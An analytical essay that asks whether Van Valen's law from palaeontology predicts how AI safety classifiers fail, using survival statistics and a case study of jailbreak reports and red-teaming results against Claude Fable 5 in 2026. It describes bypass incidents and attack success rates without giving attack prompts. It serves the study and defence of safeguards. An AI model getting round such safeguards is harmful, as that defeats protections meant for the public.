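# Does the risk that an AI safeguard is broken depend on its age? A test of Van Valen's law

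## What is Van Valen's law, and what would it say about an AI safeguard?

Van Valen's law is a generalisation about extinction that the American evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen drew from the fossil record in 1973. A taxon is any named group of organisms, such as a species, a genus (a set of related species) or a family (a set of related genera). Van Valen claimed that, among taxa with similar ways of life, a taxon's chance of dying out in the next million years does not depend on how long it has already lasted.

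The question also applies to AI safeguards, which last for a while and then fail. A safeguard is any measure a company uses to stop its large language model, the system behind a chatbot, from giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a biological weapon. One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens what users type and what the chatbot writes back, and blocks whatever looks harmful. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets past a safeguard. It is universal if it works across most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to start afresh with every question. Companies look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to attack the system. When someone finds a jailbreak, the company usually patches the safeguard, for instance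 by retraining the classifier on examples of that jailbreak.

If safeguards obey something like Van Valen's law, age alone is no reason to trust an older classifier over a newer one, though most people would. Suppose one classifier has run for a year without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, and another went live last week. The clean year is evidence about how strong the older kind of classifier is, but it doesn't improve next month's forecast for someone who already knows how often classifiers of that kind break.

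### Reading the straight lines

Van Valen wanted to show that the risk of extinction rises as a taxon ages, but found that the risk does not rise, according to Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017) in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis*. In *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*, a technical follow-up from 1979, he recalled that the journal *Science* had rejected the original paper after a referee objected that young taxa ought to die out faster. He later founded a journal and published the paper there. *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (Occam's Typewriter, 2010) gives a decent reason to expect young taxa to die out faster, which is that they tend to occupy a smaller area, and a small range generally goes with a high extinction rate.

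Van Valen plotted how many members of an extinct group survived to each age. He measured age from when each member first appeared, regardless of when it lived, and plotted the logarithm of the number of survivors against age. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* works through an example with extinct families of brachiopods, which are marine animals with two-part shells, counting the survivors at 10 million years, 20 million, 30 million and so on. In that example, 180 families lasted at least 10 million years, and only four of those lasted more than 250 million. Van Valen drew many such plots, using the durations of some 25,000 taxa.

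On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional losses appear as equal drops. The fall from 180 families to 90 looks the same size as the fall from 8 to 4, because each is a halving, while on an ordinary scale the first looks much larger. A straight line therefore means that the group loses the same fraction of its survivors in every interval, whether those survivors are young or old. On a straight line through the two brachiopod counts, the group would halve about every 44 million years, with 90 families left at an age of roughly 54 million years and 45 left at 97 million.

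With a few exceptions, Van Valen's lines were straight. They would have steepened if families had become more likely to go extinct as they aged, and flattened if families had become less likely to. Žliobaitė (2024) points out in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* that the individuals in a population rarely die off in a straight line, and that phone calls, machine breakdowns and unstable isotopes are better comparisons.

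### Hazard, half-life and shape

Applying the law to safeguards takes a few terms from survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. A safeguard survives until it is broken, and the analyst has to define a break before counting any. What should count as a break, and whether to measure age in months, attempts or money, are harder to decide than they seem. The survival curve is the share of a group of safeguards still unbroken at each age. The hazard is the chance that a safeguard unbroken so far will be broken in the next short period, divided by the length of that period.

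If the hazard changes with neither age nor date, it is a constant hazard, and survival falls exponentially:

S(t) = e^(−ht)

Here S(t) is the share of the group still unbroken at age t, h is the hazard and e is about 2.718. The natural logarithm of S(t) is −ht, so plotting it against age gives a straight line with slope −h. The half-life, the time in which half the group breaks, is about 0.69/h. The average remaining life is 1/h for a safeguard of any age.

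If the hazard is constant at 0.1 per month, the half-life is about seven months and the average life is ten months. Out of 1,000 new safeguards, about 301 are still unbroken after a year, because e^(−1.2) is 0.301. About 91 of those 301 are still unbroken after a second year, which is again 30%, so a year-old safeguard that is still unbroken has the same risk of being broken as a new one.

Other patterns need a more flexible formula, and the usual choice is the Weibull distribution:

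S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

The number λ sets how long things last overall. The Weibull shape, k, determines how the hazard changes with age. The hazard falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. The table compares three groups, with λ set so that the same share of each survives the first year.

| Weibull shape | Hazard | New safeguards that last a year | Year-old safeguards that last another year |
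|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | falls with age | 30% | 61% |
| k = 1 | constant | 30% | 30% |
| k = 2 | rises with age | 30% | 3% |

These groups have the same first-year figure, but the advice for the second year ranges from leaving the safeguard alone to replacing it immediately.

Estimates of k have errors, sometimes large ones. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* estimates k at 1.077 for the Late Cretaceous, with a 95% interval from 0.856 to 1.299, and treats this as no evidence of an age effect, though the interval also fits a mild rise or fall in extinction risk with age. Van Valen called such fitting "hardly more than curvefitting" because the fitted numbers would not show how much nonlinear effects, the ones that bend the line, contribute. He also thought it futile to test whether a line is perfectly straight, because known inaccuracies in the fossil record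 already guarantee that no observed line is.

Some lifetimes are censored, meaning they are only partly observed. We don't know the full duration of a family that is still alive, or of a safeguard that is unbroken when the record ends or when its owner withdraws it. Leaving out the living families makes lifetimes look too short, because long-lived families are the most likely to still be alive. Doubling each living family's age, on the assumption that it is on average halfway through its life, usually makes lifetimes look too long. For groups whose ages have settled into a stable distribution, Van Valen recommended a method that the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier had published in 1958, which assumes nothing about the shape of the survival curve. Suppose ten safeguards go live together. One breaks in month three, so 9/10 survive that month. In month five the company retires two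 that are still unbroken, which leaves seven under observation. One of the seven breaks in month six, so 6/7 survive that month. The estimated share surviving six months is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. The two retired safeguards count in the calculation only until they are withdrawn. This method works only if retirement is unrelated to weakness; withdrawing a filter because it is about to fail biases the estimate.

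### Why getting better might not help

If natural selection improves species, they should become harder to kill as they age, so a straight line is a surprising result. Van Valen explained it with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. A species does improve, but so do its competitors, predators and parasites, and their gains cancel its own. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, describe this as a zero-sum game in which counter-adaptations match each adaptation and average relative fitness stays the same. Van Valen wrote that "no species can ever win, and new adversaries grinningly replace the losers". The essay *Do species age?* explains that, on this view, ageing happens in a species' surroundings and not in the species itself.

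Cancellation alone doesn't give a straight line, though. If the same kind of trouble kept coming back, it would remove the species vulnerable to it and leave the hardy ones, so older groups would show lower risk. Occam's Typewriter points out that the troubles also have to be of different kinds, so that surviving one kind gives no protection against the next.

That step is the most useful part of the hypothesis for thinking about AI. The attacks on a classifier change over time, though the classifier itself doesn't wear out. If the attack that finally breaks it is of a kind nobody had tried before, a year of resisting older kinds didn't prepare it. But if attackers mostly rework familiar tricks, a year of patches should make it harder to break.

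Biologists dispute both Van Valen's law and his explanation for it. Brockhurst and colleagues report that the law has proved controversial, though they regard the broader idea of perpetual conflict between species as hugely influential. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life also rejects the explanation, because one species rarely drives another to extinction and changes in the physical environment are the main cause. The pattern can occur without the arms race that is supposed to explain it, and the same is true for safeguards. An attacker who guesses at random against a filter that never changes has the same chance of success on the thousandth try as on the first. An arms race can also fail to produce a constant hazard, since Brockhurst and colleagues note that some races settle into a stable balance and others end when one side wipes out the other. So a straight survival curve for safeguards would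 not show that attackers and defenders are evenly matched, and evidence of a race between them would not show that the curve is straight.

### Two limits that are easy to lose

Van Valen's law allows extinction rates to differ between groups. Van Valen wrote in 1973 that extinction occurs "randomly with respect to age but nonrandomly with respect to ecology". In 1979 he restated the law, confining it to "ecologically homogeneous taxa" and adding that the probability of extinction varies from group to group. Among trilobites, a group of extinct marine arthropods, early taxa died out at about twice the rate of late ones, and the ammonites of the Mesozoic, shelled relatives of the squid, died out even faster.

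For safeguards, the equivalent of an ecological group might be classifiers of similar design that guard against the same kind of misuse and come under similar attack. Each group could have its own half-life. Putting a hobbyist's keyword filter in the same sample as a classifier that a large company defends around the clock would mix two hazards, and the weaker safeguards would break first, leaving the stronger ones. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* that this sorting can make older fossil genera look safer even if no individual genus changes. A straight survivorship curve wouldn't rule out such a mixture. When Van Valen simulated groups with equal numbers of fast-dying and slow-dying taxa, the bend in the curve was hard to detect unless the rates differed by a factor of about three.

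The law is also about a group's age, not the calendar date, and even textbooks confuse the two. An extinction rate can vary widely over time yet be the same for old and young groups at any given moment. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life objects that Van Valen misread the data because extinction rates have varied tremendously through the history of life, most obviously in mass extinctions. The rates have varied, but the horizontal axis of the plots is duration, as the same page observes. *Lecture 24*, a set of teaching notes on macroevolution, states that the graphs do not imply a constant extinction rate per unit of time. In his 1979 paper, Van Valen assumed constant rates to keep the algebra manageable, and in the same passage called the assumption known to be false. He defended it by arguing that families start at different dates, so a period of high extinction catches some young and others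 old, and the effect largely averages out across ages.

Age-independence means that old and new members of a group have the same hazard on any given date, though that shared hazard may change over time. Constant hazard is a stronger condition, because the hazard must also stay the same from one date to the next, and only constant hazard gives a fixed half-life. Newman and Sibani, in *Extinction, diversity and survivorship of taxa in the fossil record*, show that hazard can be age-independent without being constant. They write p(t) for the extinction probability per unit of time at date t. The chance that a taxon alive at date t survives a further time τ is then e raised to minus the total of p between t and t + τ, which doesn't depend on the taxon's age. Their fossil data suggest that p has been falling roughly as C/t, with C a constant, and in that case the survival curve becomes (t/(t +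 τ))^C. Because extinction risk falls for taxa of all ages, this curve flattens on a logarithmic plot, which can look as if taxa become hardier with age. Over spans that are short compared with t, the bend is too slight to see, so Van Valen's straight lines are compatible with a declining extinction rate.

With safeguards, the drift could easily go the other way. If better attack tools doubled every safeguard's hazard from 0.05 per month in one year to 0.1 in the next, 55% of the safeguards launched at the start of the first year would last that year, but only 30% of the survivors would last the second. They would appear to be wearing out with age, although the hazard depends only on the date. A batch launched at the start of the second year would reveal this, because only 30% of those new safeguards would last their first year.

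### The claim and its rivals

The AI version of the law can now be stated as a testable claim that, in any given month, a safeguard that has held for a long time is as likely to be broken as one of the same kind that has just gone live and is under comparable attack. Three other claims compete with it.

| Claim | What could cause it | Old and new safeguards in the same month |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard does not depend on age | Attackers keep finding kinds of attack that earlier ones did not resemble | Break at the same rate |
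| Hazard falls with age | Patches accumulate, or the weak safeguards have already gone | Old ones break less often |
| Hazard rises with age | Attackers study a fixed target and share what they learn | Old ones break more often |
| Hazard follows the date and the attackers' effort | A new attack tool, a cash prize, a burst of publicity | Break at the same rate once effort is equal, and both rates jump together |

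The rival claim, that hazard depends on date and effort, contradicts constant hazard but is compatible with age-independence. If it is right, nobody could state a safeguard's half-life in advance, even though the safeguard's age is irrelevant. The effects of date and effort could also be mistaken for a hazard that rises or falls with age. For example, if attackers concentrate on each new release and lose interest after a month, the hazard per month would fall with age, while the hazard per attempt might stay the same.

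Fossil evidence can't show which of these holds for AI, partly because extinction is final, whereas a company can repair a broken classifier the same afternoon and keep using it. The evidence has to come from safeguards themselves. A value of k fitted to one batch launched on a single date won't be enough, because age and date advance together within the batch. Separating their effects requires comparing old and new safeguards of the same kind, under the same attack, in the same month.

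## Did the law hold up in fossils, and why can older groups look safer?

Palaeontologists have been testing Van Valen's law for fifty years, and anyone who counts broken safeguards will face the same difficulties. The law fits some groups well, including the larger orders of mammals. In many others, especially among sea animals, old taxa die out less often than young ones. This pattern can appear even if no taxon becomes more resistant to extinction as it ages, because the weak ones die out first and the stronger ones remain. That explains much of the pattern in marine genera.

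### The objections of 1975

Palaeontologists call a survivorship curve concave if it flattens, meaning risk falls with age, and convex if it steepens, meaning risk rises. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's Law* (1975), David Raup named the law and called for rigorous tests of it, like those statisticians already used to check whether lifetimes are exponential.

Raup also pointed out that if the extinction rate is constant for species, then genera and families, which are sets of species, ought to have convex curves. Suppose a genus has two species, each with a 50% chance of dying out in any million years, and no new species arise. The chance that both die in the first million years is 25%. Most surviving genera have only one species left, so the average risk for survivors over the next million years is about 42%. Yet Van Valen had reported straight lines at every rank. The same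 arithmetic applies to a company that runs two filters in a row and never repairs them. If attackers have to beat both, and the filters fail independently, the risk that the pair is broken rises with age even though each filter's risk stays constant.

Van Valen replied in 1979 that related species don't die out independently. If the two species in the example always died out together, the genus's risk would stay at 50%. Straight lines for families therefore implied that species within a family tend to die out together, and he had some evidence that they do, at least sometimes.

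The more damaging objection was about dates. Palaeontologists date a taxon by the intervals of rock in which it first and last appears, and some intervals are far longer than others. Sepkoski, in *Stratigraphic biases in the analysis of taxonomic survivorship*, simulated the resulting errors and found that they can make a concave curve look straight, especially when no taxon lasts very long. Missing fossils caused less distortion. Curves tended to keep their shape even when only 20% of the taxa were discovered, though concave curves became less concave as sampling got worse. Poor data therefore tend to hide the concavity that would count against the law.

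S. N. Salthe also published a critique in 1975, as did Foin, Valentine and Ayala. Van Valen later found only one point in these and subsequent criticisms "both valid and relevant", which was that his own threshold for rejecting poor data was a little too lenient, as Sepkoski had implicitly shown. This concession is larger than it seems because of the direction in which poor data bend the curve.

Van Valen had a better explanation for the curves that did bend. The curve for sea urchin families is convex, but it bends between about 130 and 200 million years, and few of the families originated early enough to have lasted that long. Their half-life is more than 50 million years, so there hasn't been enough time for a straight line to appear at long durations. The effect was even stronger for mammal families, and removing the bias straightened the line. AI safeguards are much younger relative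 to the lifetimes anyone would like to measure. If every safeguard in a sample went live within the past two years, none can have a recorded life of three years, and a plot that doesn't correct for this will make them all seem to wear out before then.

### What later tests found

The law's best modern support comes from mammals. Žliobaitė plotted species lifetimes for the six largest orders in the mammal fossil record, including rodents, carnivores and primates, and found the lines convincingly straight. Earlier tests on mammals had used genera or families rather than species. Some of the smaller orders don't fit, and neither do the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), whose extinction risk seems to rise with age. Žliobaitė warns that the hominin data are sparse and that the pattern may come from researchers' enthusiasm for naming new hominin species.

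Two studies estimate the Weibull shape k, which is above 1 if older taxa are at greater risk. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* covers 247 dinosaur species from six families. It estimates k for the whole Late Cretaceous and separately for the periods before and after 76 million years ago, when the number of species began to fall. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* (Jouault, Nel and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach for insect genera around the worst known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago.

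| Group | Period | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaur species | Late Cretaceous as a whole | 1.08 | 0.86–1.30 |
| Dinosaur species | Before the decline | 0.72 | 0.30–1.26 |
| Dinosaur species | During the decline, 76–66 million years ago | 1.48 | 1.05–1.93 |
| Insect genera | Before the crisis, 264–255 million years ago | 2.26 | 0.61–4.73 |
| Insect genera | During the crisis, 254.5–251.5 million years ago | 9.17 | 2.39–18.73 |
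| Insect genera | After the crisis, 234–212 million years ago | 1.77 | 0.74–3.24 |

In both studies, age matters only when the group is in trouble, and then older taxa are more likely to go extinct. The effect in dinosaurs is strongest in the Maastrichtian, roughly the last six million years before the asteroid. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* estimates k for that period at 1.733 (interval 1.136 to 2.477). On that estimate, a million-year-old species had about five times the extinction rate of a 100,000-year-old one. The study also estimates that extinction stayed high and steady throughout the Maastrichtian, which counts against the alternative explanation that the rate rose over time for species of all ages.

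The insect figures call for more caution. Taken literally, a k of 9.17 means that doubling a genus's age multiplies its risk by almost 290, while the bottom of the interval implies a factor of only 2.6. Jouault and colleagues take the calm periods as support for Van Valen's law and suggest that it may apply only in stable times. But the estimates for those periods are also well above 1, and their intervals are wide enough to include a steep rise in risk with age, so they are only weak evidence for the law, though they don't contradict it.

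Neither study establishes the cause. Jouault and colleagues speculate that old insect lineages had adapted to the forests that existed before the crisis and couldn't change fast enough when those forests disappeared. The dinosaur study suggests that old species had stopped producing anything new. It rules out small ranges as the reason old species were at risk, because dinosaurs were more widespread during the decline than before it.

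Marine genera show the opposite pattern. In 2008 Finnegan, Payne and Wang reported in *The Red Queen revisited* that young genera died out at higher rates than old ones through most of the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years. An obvious explanation is that older genera have had time to spread over a larger area and split into more species, either of which makes a genus harder to wipe out. But part of the age effect remained after a regression accounted for range and number of species. Risk also fell with age within most taxonomic orders, so the effect did not come only from mixing different kinds of animals. It was strongest among the youngest genera and vanished among the older ones. There were exceptions, including the latest Permian and the Triassic, and Finnegan and colleagues could not rule out that uneven sampling or the way taxonomists define genera produces the pattern.

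The fossil record doesn't give one answer. Benton (2016), in *Origins of Biodiversity*, concluded that extinction risk seems to depend somewhat on age, though the dependence ranges from positive to negative. Results can conflict even for a single group. Jouault and colleagues cite work on Carnivora in which recently originated lineages were more likely to die out, while Žliobaitė's plot for carnivoran species is straight, which indicates that risk doesn't change with age.

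### Shocks from outside

The main rival to the Red Queen hypothesis is the Court Jester hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named in 1999. It holds that changes in the physical environment, such as a cooling climate, moving continents or an asteroid impact, drive major evolutionary change more than competition between species does. These shocks affect species regardless of how well they have been doing, and occasionally change what a species needs to survive.

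The dinosaur evidence partly supports both views. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* tests ten possible influences and finds that only global temperature and the number of plant-eating dinosaur species had a significant effect on extinction. Cooling fits the Court Jester hypothesis, but the loss of herbivores works through relations between species. The study also estimates that each new species of duck-billed dinosaur raised the extinction rate of horned dinosaurs by 9.1%, which looks like competition. Barnosky allowed that both hypotheses might be right at different scales.

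The Court Jester view doesn't predict any particular relation between age and risk. A shock that kills regardless of age is consistent with Van Valen's law, but it means the hazard isn't constant over time. If physical disturbances recur and apply similar pressures each time, they remove the vulnerable genera early, and old genera look safer. Finnegan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results. An unfamiliar shock might do the reverse and hit the taxa best fitted to the old conditions, as Jouault and colleagues suspect happened to the insects. For AI safeguards, the closest equivalent would be a new attack method that works on many companies' filters in the same month.

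### How hidden differences lower a group's risk

Statisticians use the term "frailty" for hidden differences in strength between the members of a group. These differences can quickly lower the group's hazard, as a small example shows.

Suppose 1,000 safeguards go live together. Half are weak, with a constant hazard of 0.5 per month, and half are strong, with a constant hazard of 0.05. An observer can't tell which is which. At launch the group's hazard is the average of the two, 0.275. During the first month about 39% of the weak safeguards break but only 5% of the strong ones, so strong ones make up more than half of the survivors. The group's hazard is the average over the safeguards still unbroken, so it falls toward 0.05 as the weak ones disappear.

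| Months since launch | Weak ones unbroken | Strong ones unbroken | Group's hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 303 | 476 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 112 | 430 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 25 | 370 | 0.078 |
| 12 | 1 | 274 | 0.052 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think that safeguards become three and a half times safer in six months.

If each member's own hazard is constant, the group's hazard falls at a rate exactly equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors. At launch every safeguard in the example is 0.225 away from the average, so the variance is 0.225², or about 0.05, and the group's hazard drops by about 0.05 in the first month. Since a variance can't be negative, hidden differences of this kind can never raise a group's hazard, so the rising risk among the last dinosaurs can't come from the weaker species dying out first. If those species did differ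 in strength, the true rise with age was steeper than the estimate.

Real groups rarely consist of exactly two types. A common choice for a whole spread of strengths is the gamma distribution, under which the share of new safeguards with hazard near h is proportional to

f(h) = b^a h^(a−1) e^(−bh) / Γ(a)

Here a is the distribution's own shape number (unrelated to the Weibull k), b is its rate, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. The average hazard at launch is a/b. A safeguard with hazard h is still unbroken at age t with probability e^(−ht), so the group's survival curve is the average of e^(−ht) over all the hazards:

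S(t) = ∫ e^(−ht) f(h) dh = (b/(b + t))^a

The integral, taken over all h from zero upward, is easier than it looks. Multiplying f(h) by e^(−ht) turns e^(−bh) into e^(−(b+t)h), which gives another gamma curve with b + t in place of b, and the leftover constants are b^a/(b + t)^a. The group's hazard is the rate at which −ln S(t) grows, and that is

group hazard at age t = a/(b + t)

The risks of the survivors at age t also follow a gamma distribution, with the same shape a and rate b + t. Their variance is a/(b + t)², which equals the speed at which their mean, a/(b + t), is falling, as the rule requires.

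With a = 1 and b = 10 months, the group's hazard is 0.1 per month at the start, 0.05 after ten months and 0.025 after thirty. About 45% of these safeguards last the first year, 65% of the survivors last the second, and 74% of those last the third, even though each safeguard's own hazard stays constant. If a is large and the average a/b stays the same, the safeguards have nearly the same hazard and the group's survival curve is close to exponential.

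Two other explanations lead to the same formula. Newman and Sibani's curve for taxa that are all alike, but whose shared extinction rate declines with the calendar date, is (t/(t + τ))^C, which is the same expression with the date in place of b and C in place of a. The curve is also the same if every safeguard hardens so that its own hazard falls with age as a/(b + t). Survival data from a single batch therefore can't distinguish the three explanations, however much data there is.

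A species might truly become safer as it ages. The University of Kansas' *Scientists may have cracked the 'aging process' in species*, which describes work led by Saulsbury, gives one reason. New species start with small populations, and those that survive grow and become less vulnerable, although competitors can always replace them. Saulsbury and co-authors showed that a model built on this idea, called neutral theory, predicts how extinction risk changes with age. Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, objected that a good fit is "extremely weak evidence" for a mechanism. As a counterexample, Johnson gave a model in which species don't compete. Each species grows up to a fixed ceiling while random changes in the environment raise and lower its population. Depending on the ceiling and the amount of noise, the model produces various relations between age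 and risk, including a high risk for young species.

A roughly straight survivorship curve can also hide differences in risk within a group. In Van Valen's simulations, an even mixture of two hazard rates was hard to spot unless the rates differed about threefold. For example, if equal numbers have hazards of 0.15 and 0.05 per month, the group's hazard falls from 0.10 to 0.073 in a year. This drop of more than a quarter is about the limit of what Van Valen could detect. When the lower-hazard members were in the majority, even a large difference in rates was hard to see unless they outnumbered the others by no more than about two to one. The simulations had no noise beyond chance, so such differences would be harder to detect in real data.

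### Toughness and luck in marine genera

In July 2026, Tikhonov and colleagues tried to calculate whether hidden differences are enough to explain the marine pattern. They used the Sepkoski database, which lists when thousands of marine genera first and last appear. The boundaries between its time intervals count as extinction events, whether or not anything dramatic happened at them.

For each of 84 events, they took all the genera alive just before the event and calculated the share that survived it. They then repeated the calculation for only the genera already alive at some earlier date, moving that date further and further back. The result, which they call an event survival curve, would be flat if age made no difference. In most cases, survival improves as the sample is restricted to older genera. It improves in jumps, many of which line up with earlier large extinctions, as one would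 expect if a big extinction removes many weak genera at once. A big extinction also changes the average age of the survivors, which could produce some jumps by itself, but average age changed much more smoothly than survival did.

Their simplest model gives every genus a fixed, random toughness when it first appears. At each event, the model removes as many genera as the database records going extinct, starting with the least tough. It has no adjustable numbers and accounts for 25% of the variance in the survival curves, but it makes old genera too safe, because a genus that has survived one event is certain to survive any milder one. For instance, the database records 585 extinctions at the event 256 million years ago. In the model, all 585 are genera that appeared in the previous 34 million years or so, but some of the genera that actually went extinct were much older.

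Tikhonov and colleagues then added luck to the model. At each event, the model multiplies each genus's toughness by a new random factor, and one adjustable number sets how widely that factor varies. With no luck the model is the one just described, and with unlimited luck it becomes Van Valen's law, because past survival then doesn't help predict future survival. The best fit lies between the two and accounts for 64.3% of the variance. Its predicted survival rates are typically within six percentage points of the real ones, and it reproduces the overall fall in extinction risk with age almost perfectly. In the fitted model, about 57% of extinctions happen to genera that were tough enough to survive the event but had bad luck.

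Then they let toughness grow or decline steadily with age. If genera harden, this version should have fit noticeably better, but the fit barely improved. The best-fitting rate of change, in either direction, was below 0.001 per million years on a logarithmic scale. Over 100 million years, that would add up to about a fifteenth of the typical variation due to luck at a single event.

This is strong evidence that hardening isn't needed to explain why old marine genera look safer, but weaker evidence that hardening never happens. The model allows only one steady trend, shared by all genera for life, and a genus that toughened quickly while its population was small and then levelled off would not follow it. Tikhonov and colleagues say that individual lineages may change in ways that don't show up in the pooled figures. The earlier finding that age stops mattering among older genera doesn't settle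 whether genera harden, because either early growth or hidden differences between genera would produce it. If the differences are hidden, the remaining genera vary less once the weakest have gone, so the group's hazard falls more slowly.

Four of the 84 events don't fit the model, because the genera that died were ones it predicted would survive. Two of the four, about 282 and 245 million years ago, were mild, killing only 12% and 14% of genera, yet they eliminated unusually many very old ones. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that surviving these events took a different kind of resilience than surviving most extinctions. A single toughness score can't capture that, and smaller differences of this kind probably account for part of what the model treats as luck.

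### What a test on safeguards should expect

When safeguards of different strengths are pooled, their hazard should fall with age whether or not patching helps. So a company that shows its older filters break less often than its new ones has not shown that its patches work. The proper comparison is with a model like the one for marine genera, in which strengths differ but stay fixed. Evidence for hardening has to come from the part of the decline that this model doesn't explain.

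A rising hazard would be more informative, since hidden differences of this kind can't produce one. The main remaining explanations would be that attackers learn a fixed target and that attack tools improve with the calendar date. A straight line wouldn't prove that risk is independent of age, because the early loss of weak safeguards could cancel out a real rise with age. If the record gives only the quarter in which each break happened, it would also have Sepkoski's problem with dates.

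Averaging over a long period can also hide a shorter one in which age mattered. The dinosaur estimate for the whole Late Cretaceous is close to 1, even though old species were at greater risk during the decline. Similarly, a study of safeguards that covered two quiet years and one month of upheaval could report no age effect even if the oldest safeguards failed during that month.

Age is still useful to a buyer who can't measure strength directly. In the mixture of weak and strong safeguards, one that has lasted six months has a 94% chance of being strong, against 50% for a new one, so the older one is a much better choice. But keeping a weak safeguard for six months doesn't make it strong. How much a buyer can learn from a safeguard's survival also depends on what it survived. In the fossil curves, the big jumps come at the big extinctions, and long quiet stretches add little. Similarly,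 a filter that has survived a month of determined red-teaming may have been tested far more severely than one that has been online for a year with hardly anyone attacking it.

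## What counts as a safeguard's age and as its failure?

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later. Depending on the definition of failure, its safeguards were broken before launch, lasted two days at most, or were still unbroken when the model went offline. Their age is also open to dispute, because Anthropic later changed some safeguards and kept others, and for nearly three weeks the public couldn't attack any of them.

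### Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has extra classifiers to make it safe for general use. When one of them blocks a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have got past its restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic added that overcoming the model's own refusals doesn't switch off the classifiers, which run separately.

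A second bypass had larger consequences. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

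According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company called the bypass minor because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also said the bypass reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously.

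The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

In its reply, Anthropic accepts that the classifiers let through something they were supposed to block, but argues that what got through wasn't dangerous. Both sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the safeguard broke.

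### From one bad answer to proven misuse

The loosest definition counts a single harmful answer as a break. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 using a list of 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different vendors reviewed the apparent successes, and an answer counted as harmful if at least four agreed. Fable 5 gave 620 such answers, only six of them about cybersecurity, the subject of the June dispute. The count depends heavily on how many judges must agree. For the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on all the models in the study, the success rate against Fable 5 was 4.45% if one judge's vote was enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree.

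If a single harmful answer counts as a break, most safeguards fail too soon for their lifetimes to be worth measuring. Anthropic's own automated attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 5.4% of the time, SC Media reported at the launch, though mostly on simple tasks. The new classifier would also fail quickly by this standard. If it blocks exactly 99% of attempts, someone who tries the technique 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the tries are independent.

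A narrow bypass works on one kind of task. In Anthropic's public bug bounty, outsiders found two of these in about 100,000 attempts to attack the safeguards. If a narrow bypass counts as a failure, the safeguards were already broken on their first day unless Anthropic fixed both before the launch. Anthropic also separates minor bypasses from narrow ones that give harmful help, and says all the bypasses reported by 30 June were minor.

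A universal jailbreak is a much stricter criterion for failure, but its definition isn't settled either. Anthropic defines it as a jailbreak that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, while a UK government announcement describes it as a general way around a model's safety rules. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic was working on a standard definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The strictest criterion is proof that someone used the model to do real harm. Anthropic's review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material, but outsiders can't check the logs, and a careful attacker would try to look like an ordinary user.

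| Definition of a break | What happened | Recorded lifetime of the launch safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful answer | Anthropic's own automated attacks sometimes succeeded | Zero |
| A bypass for one kind of task | The bug bounty found two | Zero, unless Anthropic fixed both first |
| A bypass reported after launch, however minor | Amazon told officials on 11 June | Two days at most |
| A narrow bypass that gives harmful help | None by 30 June, according to Anthropic | Unbroken at three days |
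| A universal jailbreak | None known by 30 June | Unbroken at three days |
| Proven misuse | Anthropic's review found none | Unbroken at three days |

The security expert Bruce Schneier used something like the third definition in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), while Anthropic prefers the stricter ones. The company has an interest in a strict definition, but one is also closer to what the public worries about.

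Neither the loosest nor the strictest definition is useful for testing Van Valen's law. Under the loosest, every break happens at age zero, so there are no older safeguards to compare with new ones. Under the strictest, there may be no breaks at all, and three days without a break is very little evidence. A safeguard with a constant hazard of one break per day, or a half-life of about 17 hours, would still have a 5% chance of lasting three days, so we can't confidently rule out a hazard that high.

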